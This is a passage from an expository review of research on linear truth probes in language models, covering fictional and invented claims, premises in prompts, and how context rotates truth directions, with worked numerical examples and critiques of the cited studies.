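To test whether one switch serves all frames, experimenters could learn **u** from prompts with explicit instructions and apply it unchanged to the premise "In this novel, Paris is an Italian city", followed by either "In the novel, which country is Paris in?" or "In reality, which country is Paris in?". If there is one switch, the natural value along **u** at the end of the first question should resemble the value under "only consider the context", and the value at the end of the second should resemble the one under "ignore the context". Swapping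 only those values should then swap the answers "Italy" and "France" about as often as using a direction learned on novels would, while random directions should fail. The same should hold for "Suppose Paris were in Italy" and for a character who believes Paris is in Italy. If **u** did as badly as the colour direction did on materials, 9% against 57%, each frame would seem to have its own switch.

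Questions about the Eiffel Tower would make the test harder, because answering them takes a stored fact as well as the premise, and a switch that turned off memory entirely would lose that fact. Minder and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in arithmetic. Their models gave the answer that fit the context more reliably when the context stated it outright, as in (5 + 1)/2 = 7, than when it changed only one step, as in 5 + 1 = 8, and left the model to work out the rest.

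## How truth probes place claims about fictional and invented things

In the experiments so far, the prompt contains something that competes with stored knowledge or with another claim. A prompt can also contain a claim with no story around it, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Bikini Bottom is the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, and in the cartoon the claim is true. The city doesn't exist, so the claim can't be confirmed in the real world, but its negation, "Bikini Bottom is not located in the Pacific Ocean", is no better because it suggests that the city is somewhere else. By contrast, "Riga is in Estonia" is an ordinary falsehood, and its negation is true.

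Bertrand Russell held that a sentence about something that doesn't exist, such as the present King of France, is false. P. F. Strawson replied that the question of its truth doesn't arise. People who train truth probes usually avoid the dispute by using only statements about real things, but a model in use will also process statements about unreal things, and it could have learned more about some of these things than others.

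| Claim | In the world | In a fiction | What the model could have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | True | Not applicable | A great deal |
| Reggane is in Algeria | True | Not applicable | Perhaps very little |
| Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific | Neither | True | A fair amount, all of it from fiction |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | Neither | No such fiction | Nothing, because a program made up both names |

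### A third class beside true and false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, define "neither" relative to K, what the model has stored. A statement φ is true for the model if P(φ | K) reaches a threshold, false if P(not φ | K) reaches its own threshold, and neither if both fall short. For example, with both thresholds at 0.8, a claim is neither if it and its negation each have probability 0.5.

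On this definition, the claim about Reggane is neither true nor false for a model that never learned about the town, although it is true in the world. The claim about Bikini Bottom may not fall into this category, because the model's training data contains plenty of text that supports it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoided this problem by using only invented names that appear neither in reality nor in fiction. Their statements are about which countries cities are in, what drugs are used for and what words mean, and each has an affirmative and a negated form.

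An ordinary truth probe has no separate category for claims about fictional or invented things. A reading near 0.5 could mean that the model has no information or that the probe is poor. In tests on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave three existing kinds of probe a way to abstain. They used examples held back from training to work out which labels were plausible for each reading, and counted the answer as "neither" unless exactly one of "true" and "false" was plausible. The probes still often confidently classified claims about invented things as true or false.

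Their own probe, sAwMIL, reads the activations at every word instead of only the last. It uses three classifiers, each of which separates one class (true, false or neither) from the other two. Training a classifier starts with finding the words whose activations best distinguish its class, looking only at the part that completes the claim ("Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia"). The classifier is then trained on those words. They converted the three classifiers' scores into probabilities. This probe did better than existing ones on the subject it was trained on and on subjects it had not seen.

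Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that the directions for true and false are not opposites. A measure called effective rank would be 1 if the two directions lay on a single line and 2 if they were independent, and for sAwMIL it was 1.93. They conclude that models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically, but the way they trained the classifiers could produce the same result even if the encoding were symmetric. Suppose true statements average (1, 1) in a two-number activation space, false ones (−1, 1) and invented ones (0, −1), so that truth and falsehood are mirror images. A difference of means gives (1.5, 1) for "true against the rest" and (−1.5, 1) for "false against the rest". The cosine of the angle between these directions is about −0.38, rather than the −1 of exact opposites, because both also point away from the invented claims. The finding is good evidence for a dimension beyond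 the one that separates true from false, but weaker evidence that models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically.

Steering suggests that the model uses the direction for true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added this direction to the activation just before the word that completes a claim, then subtracted it, and compared the effect on the correct word with the effect on random words of the same length. The extra effect on the correct word was 0.44 in standardised units, compared with 0.16 for a difference-of-means direction. The test covered only the direction for true, so it cannot show that the model uses the direction for neither.

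That third direction might simply reflect whether a name is familiar. "Staakess" and "Marbate" are unreal, but the model has also never seen them, and a classifier could separate them from Riga on that basis alone. Claims from well-known fiction help to distinguish the two explanations because they are unreal but familiar.

### Changing which claims count as true

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, added such claims to the same three subjects. They took fictional cities from Wikipedia's lists, drugs and diseases from catalogues of fictional medicine, and invented words from Dothraki, Na'vi and Roald Dahl. They also generated new names that resemble the fictional ones.

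They then asked how far a truth probe has to move if somebody decides that a group of unreal claims is true after all.

1. They train a baseline probe, of the sAwMIL type, on activations from one chosen layer. Real true statements get the label "true". False, fictional and invented statements get "not true", and so do vectors of random noise with the same overall statistics as real activations.
2. They move one group, for example all the fictional claims, to the "true" side.
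3. They train the probe again on the same activations with the new labels.
4. They compare the two probes. The cosine between the old and the new direction shows how far the boundary has turned (1 means not at all), and the difference in offset shows how far it has slid.
5. They run both probes on a held-out set of real true statements, and count those that the baseline accepted and the new probe rejects.

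They call each of these a retraction, and the retraction rate is

ρ = (accepted before, rejected after) / (accepted before)

For word meanings, the baseline probes of 21 models together accepted 10,301 true statements. Relabelling one set of invented claims made the new probes reject 522 of those true statements, so ρ, the share retracted, is about 5%. The models do not change, since each reads every statement alone and only the researchers' labels differ. A retraction therefore shows how close the invented claims lie to the real ones in the activations.

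The results depend heavily on the version of the paper, which first appeared as *Representational Stability of Truth*. An earlier version covered 16 models and the current one covers 21. The table gives the percentage of all held-out true statements that flipped to "not true", with both figures where the current version has two sets of invented claims.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities, 16 models | Cities, 21 models | Drugs, 16 | Drugs, 21 | Words, 16 | Words, 21 |
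|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented claims | 2.1 | 0.7, 0.9 | 4.5 | 2.7, 2.8 | 32.7 | 4.1, 4.7 |
| Fictional claims | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Only those true in their fiction | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Random noise | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

In the earlier figures, treating invented claims as true greatly disrupts the boundary, while treating fictional ones as true hardly affects it. In the current figures, this gap disappears for words and reverses for cities, and relabelling noise disrupts the boundary about as much as relabelling either kind of claim. Dies and colleagues do not explain the change. The extra models can't be the cause, because the original 16 are among the 21 and the number of flipped word statements still fell from 3,233 to 522. One possible cause is the second set of invented names. The new design relabels one set and leaves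 the other as "not true", so the boundary would shift less if the probe can hardly tell the two sets apart.

Even in the earlier version, the order depended on the probe. With a difference-of-means probe, relabelling fictional claims flipped 23.8% of the true city statements, 46.7% of the drug statements and 16.8% of the word statements. Relabelling invented claims flipped 3% or less in each subject. A small example shows how this can happen. Again let the true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1), so that θ = (2, 0). Now label as true an equal number of fictional statements that average (2, 7). The "true" average moves to (2.5, 4), θ becomes (1.5, 3) and the midpoint between the two averages becomes (1.75, 2.5). The score of the typical true statement at (3, 1) falls from +2 to about −2.6.

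In the 16-model version, fictional claims occupied a separate region in most models, while invented ones lay near the real statements. A distant group shifts an average a lot, but a classifier like sAwMIL can often accommodate it without affecting the rest. Dies and colleagues therefore treat the difference-of-means result as an artefact and prefer sAwMIL. That is reasonable, but the claim about familiarity then depends on sAwMIL, whose own result mostly disappeared when the experiment grew.

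### Reading a hundred unreal claims first

The evidence from prompting is stronger. Dies and colleagues put 100 of the unreal claims before a true statement about the real world and asked models whether the statement was true, false or neither. After a list of claims about invented cities, the median model retracted 51 to 53% of the city facts it had accepted without a list. After a list about fictional cities, the median model retracted 27%. The order of the conditions stayed largely the same with lists of 20 or 50 claims, or with a different baseline.

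Nothing in a list about Norminsk bears on whether Surat is in India, so a competent reader would keep every one of these facts. The models stop accepting some of them, and do so more often with invented names. It is less clear whether the models come to believe that the facts are false. Dies and colleagues count both "false" and "neither" as "not true", and a model that has just read 100 meaningless claims may start answering "neither" to everything, which would be a poor habit but not a belief that Surat lies outside India. Even with no list, the models in the 16-model version accepted only 61% of the true city statements.

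To check that fiction was more familiar, Dies and colleagues measured the average probability each model gave to the words completing a claim, such as the name of the country. These are the figures for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B.

| Subject | Real, true | Real, false | Fictional | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.236 | 0.229 | 0.167 | 0.022 |
| Drugs | 0.378 | 0.363 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
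| Words | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.033 | 0.003 |

Fictional cities are close to real ones on this measure, but fictional drugs are much closer to invented ones. One source of the fictional drugs is *The Thackery T. Lambshead Pocket Guide to Eccentric & Discredited Diseases*, and few people have read about its cures. In the 16-model version, the gap between invented and fictional lists was also widest for cities (36.3% of true statements retracted for invented cities, 26.1% for fictional ones) and narrow for drugs (27.1% and 24.6%). This fits the familiarity explanation, but three subjects are too few to establish it.

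### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable events

A story can also depart from reality through its events. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for directions that separate four kinds of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). An impossible event breaks a law of nature but might happen in a world with different laws, while an inconceivable one makes no sense in any world, because "yesterday" is not the kind of thing that can chill a drink. Fantasy is full of impossible events, so a model that reads it well should distinguish them from nonsense.

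For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differ only in the critical phrase and subtracted the activation at the final full stop of one sentence from that of the other. They call the average of these differences a modal difference vector. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence scores higher along the vector. In models with at least two billion parameters, this matched or beat the usual method of comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each sentence. It also worked on sentences built to mislead, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", which reorders the words of an ordinary sentence.

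The distinctions appeared in the same order with increasing model size, training time and layer depth. Inconceivable events became distinguishable from the rest first. The distinction between improbable and impossible events came last, and children also find it hard.

Lepori and colleagues then compared the vectors with people's judgements. They scored each sentence along three vectors and used a simple statistical model to predict from these scores what share of people would put the sentence in each category. For each prediction, they fitted the model without the sentence being predicted. The examples below use Gemma-2-9B and show the percentage of people who called an event possible, next to the two predictions.

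| Event | People (%) | Predicted from the vectors (%) | Predicted from sentence probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100 | 99 | 70 |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5 | 9 | 57 |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100 | 94 | 59 |
| Staying awake for five days | 53 | 67 | 63 |
| Staying awake for five years | 5 | 25 | 60 |

Sentence probability hardly distinguishes these events, while the vectors track people's judgments even where people disagree, as they do about five days without sleep. The vectors have a slight advantage in this comparison because they supply three numbers per sentence and sentence probability supplies one. But scores along three random directions also did worse than the vectors, so the number of inputs doesn't fully explain the difference.

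The vector separating impossible from inconceivable events also tracked how easily people could picture what a sentence described. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may tell the two kinds of event apart by trying to imagine the scene.

These vectors measure how far an event is from what could happen, not whether a claim is true. Bikini Bottom's location in the Pacific is geographically plausible, while a fire-breathing dragon is impossible, even though it exists in its story. A truth probe trained on everyday facts might partly detect plausibility, and it would then score a claim about the dragon lower because it is implausible rather than because it is untrue.

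### The test that is missing

None of the three studies tests whether a model represents what is true inside a fiction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad excluded fiction, and Lepori and colleagues used events that belong to no particular story. Dies and colleagues came closest. They relabelled claims that are true in their fiction as "true" and left the other fictional claims as "not true". But they scored the new probe only on true statements about the real world, so their results do not show whether it learned to distinguish the two groups of fictional claims.

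A direct test would use pairs of claims about the same fictional world, one true in the books and the other false. "Frodo comes from the Shire" and "Boromir comes from Gondor" are true in Tolkien's novels, and swapping the places makes both false. Every name then occurs equally often in true and false claims, so no single word indicates whether a claim is true. Asking the model which claims are right would show which pairs it knows well enough to test. This test differs from asking whether Frodo is real or fictional, which researchers have done with fine-tuned models.

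Such pairs also simplify the arithmetic. If a truth reading is the mixture r = a·c + b·w, with c now standing for truth in the fiction, then w is the same for both members of a pair, since neither claim is true in the world. Subtracting one reading from the other removes w and leaves 2a. The result is the same whether the experimenter follows Russell or Strawson on the value of w.

A probe trained only on real facts can first be tested on whether it ranks a claim that is true in the books, such as "Frodo comes from the Shire", above a false one. If it does so about half the time, its direction does not track truth in fiction. If it does so nearly always, then either one direction covers both kinds of truth or the probe is picking up how often "Frodo" and "Shire" occur together. Negated claims would separate these explanations, because "Frodo does not come from the Shire" keeps the association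 but is false in the books. Pairs of invented claims, such as "Norminsk is in Jamoates" and "Norminsk is in Marbate", have no right answer, so a probe that ranks them consistently must be picking up something other than truth. A second probe, trained on claims from one fictional world and tested on another, would show whether the model has a general signal for truth in fiction, even if the probe trained on real facts misses it.

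Dies and colleagues have already marked which of their fictional claims hold in the fiction they come from, and they wrote a negated form of each. A first version of the test would therefore need little more than running their baseline probe on those claims and comparing its readings for the ones that hold and the ones that don't.

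## How a premise in the prompt changes the truth reading of the next sentence

The probes in the previous section mostly read each claim by itself. A probe that tracks truth in context also has to respond when the text before a claim changes. Schouten and colleagues measured this response in four models from 2023 and 2024. Two were Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and two were versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, before and after instruction training. The results are now dated, but the scoring method would work on any model whose activations researchers can read.

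### A premise marked correct or incorrect

One set of prompts uses school science questions, such as when New York has its shortest period of daylight, with December and June as the options. Each prompt then gives one or more premises, such as 'The statement "December is during the winter for New York." is correct.' The last line is the hypothesis, the sentence that the probe reads, for example that answering the question with "December" is correct. The premises entail this hypothesis and contradict the one that names June. To deny a premise, the experimenters change only the word "correct" to "incorrect".

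In the other set, the sentences describe a picture that the model is not given. The premise might be "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet". Schouten and colleagues avoided negating such sentences with "not", because "Four children are not playing in some water" still suggests that there are four children.

The hypothesis can end in "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe reads the activations at the full stop after that word. The reading for a hypothesis without premises, p(h), is the average of the reading for the "correct" version and one minus the reading for the "incorrect" version. If the readings for the two versions are 0.7 and 0.4, p(h) is (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65.

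The premise effect is the change that an affirmed premise, written q⁺, makes to the reading:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

Adding the premise should raise the probe's truth reading for an entailed hypothesis and lower it for a contradicted one. If the reading never changed much, the probe would be measuring what the model represents as true regardless of the prompt.

Four error scores then measure whether the reading responds sensibly to other premises. Each is expressed as a multiple of the premise effect, so that probes with strong and weak responses can be compared. The denied premise is written q⁻.

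- E1 = |p(h; scrambled premise) − p(h)| / |PE|. Random letters replace those of the premise, so the reading should not change.
- E2 = |p(h; unrelated premise) − p(h)| / |PE|. The premise is a real sentence with no bearing on the hypothesis, so again nothing should change.
- E3 = max{(p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, 0}. This is above zero when denying the premise moves the reading in the same direction as affirming it.
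- E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|. This is above zero whenever it matters to the reading whether the prompt affirms or denies the premise.

### Accepting the premise or judging it

E3 and E4 correspond to the two policies for a bare premise. If a model takes the prompt at face value, E3 is zero, because a denied premise should never support what the affirmed premise supports. If the model relies on its own view, E4 is zero, because the words "correct" and "incorrect" make no difference.

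Suppose a model gives the premise about winter a probability of 0.9, and the December hypothesis a probability of 0.95 if the premise is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the model accepts what the prompt states, the hypothesis gets 0.95 after the affirmed premise and 0.2 after the denied one. If it uses its own probability for the premise instead, the hypothesis gets 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875 in both cases. The scores below assume a reading of 0.5 without any premise.

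| Policy | Premise affirmed | Premise denied | PE | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Own view | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |

The second policy is odd because, by the rules of probability, a model that had already accounted for both possibilities would have given the hypothesis 0.875 before it processed the premise, and the premise effect would be zero. The policy makes sense only for a model that had learned the fact about winter but had not used it until the prompt mentioned it.

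No probe can score zero on both errors. Let x be the effect of the denied premise as a fraction of the effect of the affirmed one:

x = (p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE

Then E3 is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and E4 is |x − 1|. For x between 0 and 1, the sum is x + (1 − x) = 1. For negative x, E3 is 0 and E4 is 1 − x, which is more than 1. For x above 1, the sum is 2x − 1, which is also more than 1. Neither policy can account for this last case, because denying the premise then supports the hypothesis more than affirming it does. The sum is therefore never below 1, so a low score on one error only indicates which policy the reading resembles.

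### Readings from Llama 2

The table gives average readings for the smaller Llama 2 model. Each row uses a logistic regression probe at the layer where that probe was most accurate. Schouten and colleagues trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises.

| Prompts and training | Entailed, premise affirmed | Entailed, premise denied | No premise | Contradicted, premise denied | Contradicted, premise affirmed |
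|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, trained without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Science, trained with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Pictures, trained without premises | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Pictures, trained with premises | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

For the science probe trained with premises, an affirmed premise raises the reading of an entailed hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.92, a premise effect of 0.42, and lowers that of a contradicted hypothesis to 0.10, an effect of −0.40. After a denied premise, the reading of the entailed hypothesis is 0.60. These averages give an E3 of 0.10/0.42, or 0.24, and an E4 of 0.32/0.42, or 0.76. The denied premise therefore seems to give the hypothesis about a quarter of the support that the affirmed one does.

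The published scores for the same probe are different, 0.08 for E3 and 1.16 for E4. Schouten and colleagues calculated them for each pair of premise and hypothesis and averaged them after discarding extreme values, so they need not match. The 0.50 may also be misleading, because it appears to average entailed and contradicted hypotheses together. The entailed ones are correct answers to school science questions, so the probe may well have put them above 0.50 with no premise. If they averaged 0.64, the premise effect would be 0.28, the denied premise would lower the reading slightly, and E4 would be 1.14. This interpretation fits the published scores better, and it implies that the probe mostly behaves as if the model takes the prompt at face value.

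The probe trained without premises also responds to them, with average readings of 0.78 for entailed hypotheses and 0.24 for contradicted ones. Training a probe on isolated facts therefore does not ensure that it measures only truth in the world. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was both better than chance and insensitive to premises, so they doubt that these models represent prior beliefs fully independently of the context. They also found that training with and without premises can produce different directions, and *How Context Shapes Truth* later measured the angle between such directions.

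The science prompts provide less evidence about false premises than they seem to. An affirmed science premise and what follows from it are both true in the world, so a reading of 0.92 could come from accepting the premise or from recalling the answer. Denying the premise makes the prompt assert something false, but it only removes a reason to believe "December" and doesn't make that answer wrong.

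The picture prompts isolate truth in context, because the model has no stored knowledge about a picture it cannot see. The readings of 0.93 and 0.06 in the last row of the table are therefore good evidence that a truth direction can track what follows from the prompt alone. But after the prompt has called "Four children are playing in some water" an incorrect description, the probe still gives hypotheses like "The children are wet" an average reading of 0.77. Stored knowledge about the premise cannot explain this, since the model has none. Perhaps the word "incorrect" has too little effect on the reading, but a careful reader might also guess that only one detail of the description is wrong, such as the number of children, and still expect the children to be wet.

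The picture probe trained without premises did even worse: it gave entailed hypotheses a higher reading after a denied premise (0.75) than after an affirmed one (0.67). The wording of a hypothesis in this dataset often reveals its label, and Schouten and colleagues suspect that the probe partly learned these cues instead of truth.

### Premises that should change nothing

One scrambled premise turned "The milky way is made of stars" into "Yld vvstg lpd je ihmu ye xnnns", which the prompt marked as correct or incorrect like any other statement. The next table gives the effect of scrambled and unrelated premises as a multiple of the real premise's effect, again for the most accurate logistic regression probes.

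| Prompts and training | 7B, scrambled (E1) | 7B, unrelated (E2) | 13B, scrambled (E1) | 13B, unrelated (E2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, trained without premises | 1.04 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| Science, trained with premises | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Pictures, trained without premises | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Pictures, trained with premises | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

In the smaller model, nonsense shifted the probe's truth reading about half as much as a real premise did when the probe was trained with premises, and about as much as a real premise did when it was trained without them. The larger model was no more consistent, and in one case nonsense had 1.8 times the effect of the real premise. Schouten and colleagues conclude that these probes do not justify talking about what a model believes. They trained probes in several ways, so a flaw in one method is less likely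 to explain the results.

Some of this may come from the comparison. Any premise makes the prompt longer and changes its format, which could shift the activations at the last full stop whatever the premise means. E1 and E2 also use absolute values, so small movements up and down add up instead of cancelling. Using the scrambled premise as the baseline, instead of no premise, would separate the effect of meaning from the effect of an extra line. The supposedly unrelated science statements are also sometimes relevant. For a question about why fog reduces visibility, they include "Clouds / dusts block visible light".

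The model's own answers were less accurate than the probes. Schouten and colleagues measured these answers by comparing the probabilities that the smaller Llama 2 gave to "correct" and "incorrect" as the next word. After an affirmed premise, the answers were right for 80% of the science hypotheses and 62% of the picture hypotheses, while probes trained with premises reached 96% and 95%. The model's activations therefore contained information about what followed from the premise that it did not use in its answers.

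### Instruction tuning and a direct intervention

Schouten and colleagues compared the two versions of OLMo by the ratio of E3 to E4 at each layer, on the science prompts. In the later layers, the instruction-tuned version leaned more towards E4 errors, meaning its readings depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise. They take this to mean that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true. That seems plausible, since an assistant has to work with what its user supplies, but the evidence comes from one pair of models. The effect of later training on whether a model gives the supplied answer or the stored one has also differed across model families.

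They also tested whether the model uses the truth direction when it works out what follows from a premise. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, they shifted the activations of affirmed premises along the truth direction towards "false", in layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. They then took the truth reading of the hypothesis, whose activations they had not directly changed. Readings for entailed hypotheses fell by at most about ten percentage points, and readings for contradicted hypotheses rose.

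The strongest evidence is that the two kinds of hypothesis moved in opposite directions. If later words had simply copied the shift from the premise, both would have moved towards "false". Instead, the change depended on how the hypothesis was related to the premise, as expected if the model uses the premise's position along the truth direction to judge the hypothesis. The effect is modest. Replacing "correct" with "incorrect" in the prompt lowered the reading for entailed hypotheses by nearly thirty points on comparable probes, and the intervention reproduced about a third of that drop. Directions from logistic regression, the most accurate method, had less effect than those from a difference of means, so a direction that classifies statements well is not always the one the model uses most.

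### Probes trained on plain facts, applied to passages

A probe is more useful if it can be trained on simple facts and then applied to documents. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained four kinds of probe on short statements about animals, cities, chemical symbols, inventors, science and Spanish vocabulary, such as "The salmon is a fish". They then used the probes to judge answers and summaries that were supposed to rest on a text in the prompt:

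- For SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions with passages, they took 1,000 questions and paired each with its correct answer and a random wrong one.
- For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with passages, they flipped answers to balance right and wrong ones.
- For XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, they paired each true summary with one from a collection of unfaithful summaries.

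The probes distinguished right from wrong answers better than chance on all three, and generally did better when the prompt listed the possible answers or included worked examples. Later work cites this as evidence that probes trained on facts generalise to answers based on a passage.

Bao and colleagues distinguish agreement with a passage from truth in the world, but their tests do not separate the two. The questions are about real facts, so the answer the passage supports is normally also true, as with the Bordeaux statements in the two-by-two test. One SciQ question asks what compounds that accept electrons are called, and a model could recall "oxidants" without reading the passage. Replacing the answers in the passages with false ones, as the knowledge-conflict researchers did, would show whether the probes follow the passage or the facts.

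The summaries come closer to testing truth in context, because a model is unlikely to have stored the details of a particular news story, such as who was one shot behind the leaders of a golf tournament. But the true and false summaries come from different collections, so a probe might detect a difference in style.

In another experiment, Bao and colleagues put five solved examples before a multiple-choice question. The probes did almost as well when three of the examples had wrong answers as when all five were right. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that even nonsense moves a reading. Schouten and colleagues compared a prompt with extra lines to one without, while Bao and colleagues compared two prompts of the same format, mainly by how well the probe ranked right answers above wrong ones. If extra text moves every reading by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same.

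Bao and colleagues also give a reason to expect newer models to do better. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, the smaller of the two Llama 2 models above, but succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although any score above chance counted as success. A model that represents a fact and its negation inconsistently will probably also handle a premise marked "incorrect" badly, so some of the errors in Llama 2 may reflect a weak model more than anything general about truth directions.

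### Why the truth of one sentence bears on the next

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why a model trained only to predict text would represent truth, and why a false sentence would affect how it processes an unrelated one. According to its truth co-occurrence hypothesis, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the second better.

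They look for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as true or false. Only about 2.1% of the events with a definite label were false. The chance that two events from the same article were both false was 0.0009, compared with 0.00044 if falsehoods were spread at random. So when one event in an article is false, the chance that another is false rises from about 2.1% to about 4.3%. This is weaker support than the numbers suggest, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reports that a strike was called off, the strike is labelled false even though the article makes no false claim. The hypothesis may well be right about conspiracy websites, but these articles provide little evidence about that.

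To show that the pattern is enough to produce a truth direction, Ravfogel and colleagues trained tiny transformers on artificial sequences of four symbols, x y x′ y′. In words, a sequence might be "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a fraction ρ of the sequences, both answers are correct. In the rest, random answers replace both. The first answer therefore tells the model whether to trust its memory for the second. Knowing which kind of sequence it is in saves the model, on average,

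H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the last symbol, provided there are many possible answers. This is a full bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

In the main experiment, 99% of the sequences were true and the model had one layer with one attention head. Its training went through two phases.

1. Within the first 1,000 batches, the model memorised the facts. It then gave the stored answer a probability close to 1 in the last position, even after a false first pair.
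2. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, a truth direction appeared quite abruptly. Around the same time, the model became less confident in the stored answer after a false first pair.

The delay was longer when false sequences were rarer. A truth direction still appeared when 99.9% of sequences were true, but not when all were true, because it would then not have improved the model's predictions.

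A simplified version of the model, with fixed attention, shows how the truth direction can arise. For the subject "capital of France", the attention head adds a vector for "Paris" and subtracts one for the subject. For an answer, it adds a vector for the subject that the answer belongs to and subtracts one for the answer. If the answer is "Paris", these four vectors cancel. If it is "Rome", the sum is "Paris" minus "Rome" plus "capital of Italy" minus "capital of France". This sum has length √4 = 2 if the four vectors each have length 1 and are at right angles.

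The model then rescales the whole vector to a fixed length. Suppose the rest of the vector is a signal of length 1 for "British". After a true pair, that signal stays at 1. After a false pair, rescaling shrinks it to 1/√(1 + 4), or about 0.45, and the model predicts "British" with less confidence. The rescaling also makes true and false sequences linearly separable, which they were not before. A false first statement therefore makes the model rely less on its memory in general, even when the second statement has nothing to do with the first.

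In this toy world, an answer counts as true if it is the one that usually follows the subject in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one way a truth direction could arise, and do not expect large models to work exactly this way. But they found the same two phases in small, otherwise ordinary transformers trained on English sentences, again with true paired with true and false with false.

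They then tested one prediction in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, with sentences about which language a person speaks. The right answer was about 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, so a probability of 0.60, for example, would fall to 0.13. Adding a "true" direction at layer 11, the average true activation minus the average false one, made the right answer more probable again, even after false sentences. This does not prove that the false sentences had their effect through that direction, because adding it might raise the probability of the right answer in any context. A stricter test would be to swap the values that occur naturally after true and false sentences, as Shih and colleagues did for authority.

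Co-occurrence explains only part of the results of the science and picture experiments. It gives a model a reason to respond to an unrelated premise, because a speaker who has just said something false deserves less trust on the next point. The unrelated premise in E2 is therefore slightly more relevant than the scoring assumes, though letters in random order should still have no effect. But co-occurrence cannot explain why an affirmed premise raises the reading of one hypothesis to 0.93 and lowers that of another to 0.06. A general increase in trust would raise both, so the model must also use what the sentences mean.

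A novel contains many statements that are false in the world, so a model that tracks only how reliable a text is would rely less and less on its stored facts as the story goes on. This would match what Dies and colleagues observed when models stopped accepting true facts about cities after a long list of invented ones. In a novel where Paris is in Italy, a model can keep Bordeaux in France throughout only if it represents which facts the story has changed.

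## How the direction separating true from false turns when context is added

Schouten and colleagues found that premises can change a truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma later measured how far a passage in the prompt turns such a direction at each layer.

### One statement, four prompts

Each prompt contains a statement, such as "Lough Foyle is a territory of United Kingdom", followed by either the word "None" or a passage, in this case about the British and Irish claims to the inlet. The prompt then lists "Yes" and "No" as options (A) and (B), in random order, and specifies which answer the model must write and justify. Each statement has four prompts, because either answer can be required, with or without the passage.

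Adarsh and colleagues recorded the activation **a** at the last position before the model starts to write. The answer that matches the dataset's label counts as true and the other as false. The truth vector of a statement, at a given layer, is

**v** = **a**(true answer) − **a**(false answer)

Let **v**₀ be the vector without the passage and **v**₁ the vector with it. Two numbers compare them:

θ = arccos( **v**₁·**v**₀ / (|**v**₁| |**v**₀|) )

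m = |**v**₁|² / |**v**₀|²

Here θ is an angle, not the truth direction that had the same symbol earlier. It is 0° if the passage leaves the direction unchanged, 90° if the two directions have nothing in common and 180° if the passage reverses it. When m is above 1, the passage has moved the true and false answers further apart. (The formula squares the lengths, although the paper also describes m as a ratio of distances.)

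Suppose each activation has two entries. Without the passage, the activations are (3, 1) for the true answer and (1, 1) for the false one, so **v**₀ = (2, 0). With the passage, they are (5, 4) and (3, 2), so **v**₁ = (2, 2). The product **v**₁·**v**₀ is 4, and the lengths of **v**₁ and **v**₀ are about 2.83 and 2, so the cosine is 0.71 and θ is 45°. The squared lengths are 8 and 4, so m is 2. The passage also shifts the average of the two activations from (2, 1) to (4, 3), but the subtraction removes any shift that the two answers share. Removing it is an advantage over the readings from Llama 2, which moved even when the added premise was nonsense.

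### Eight sets of statements and three phases

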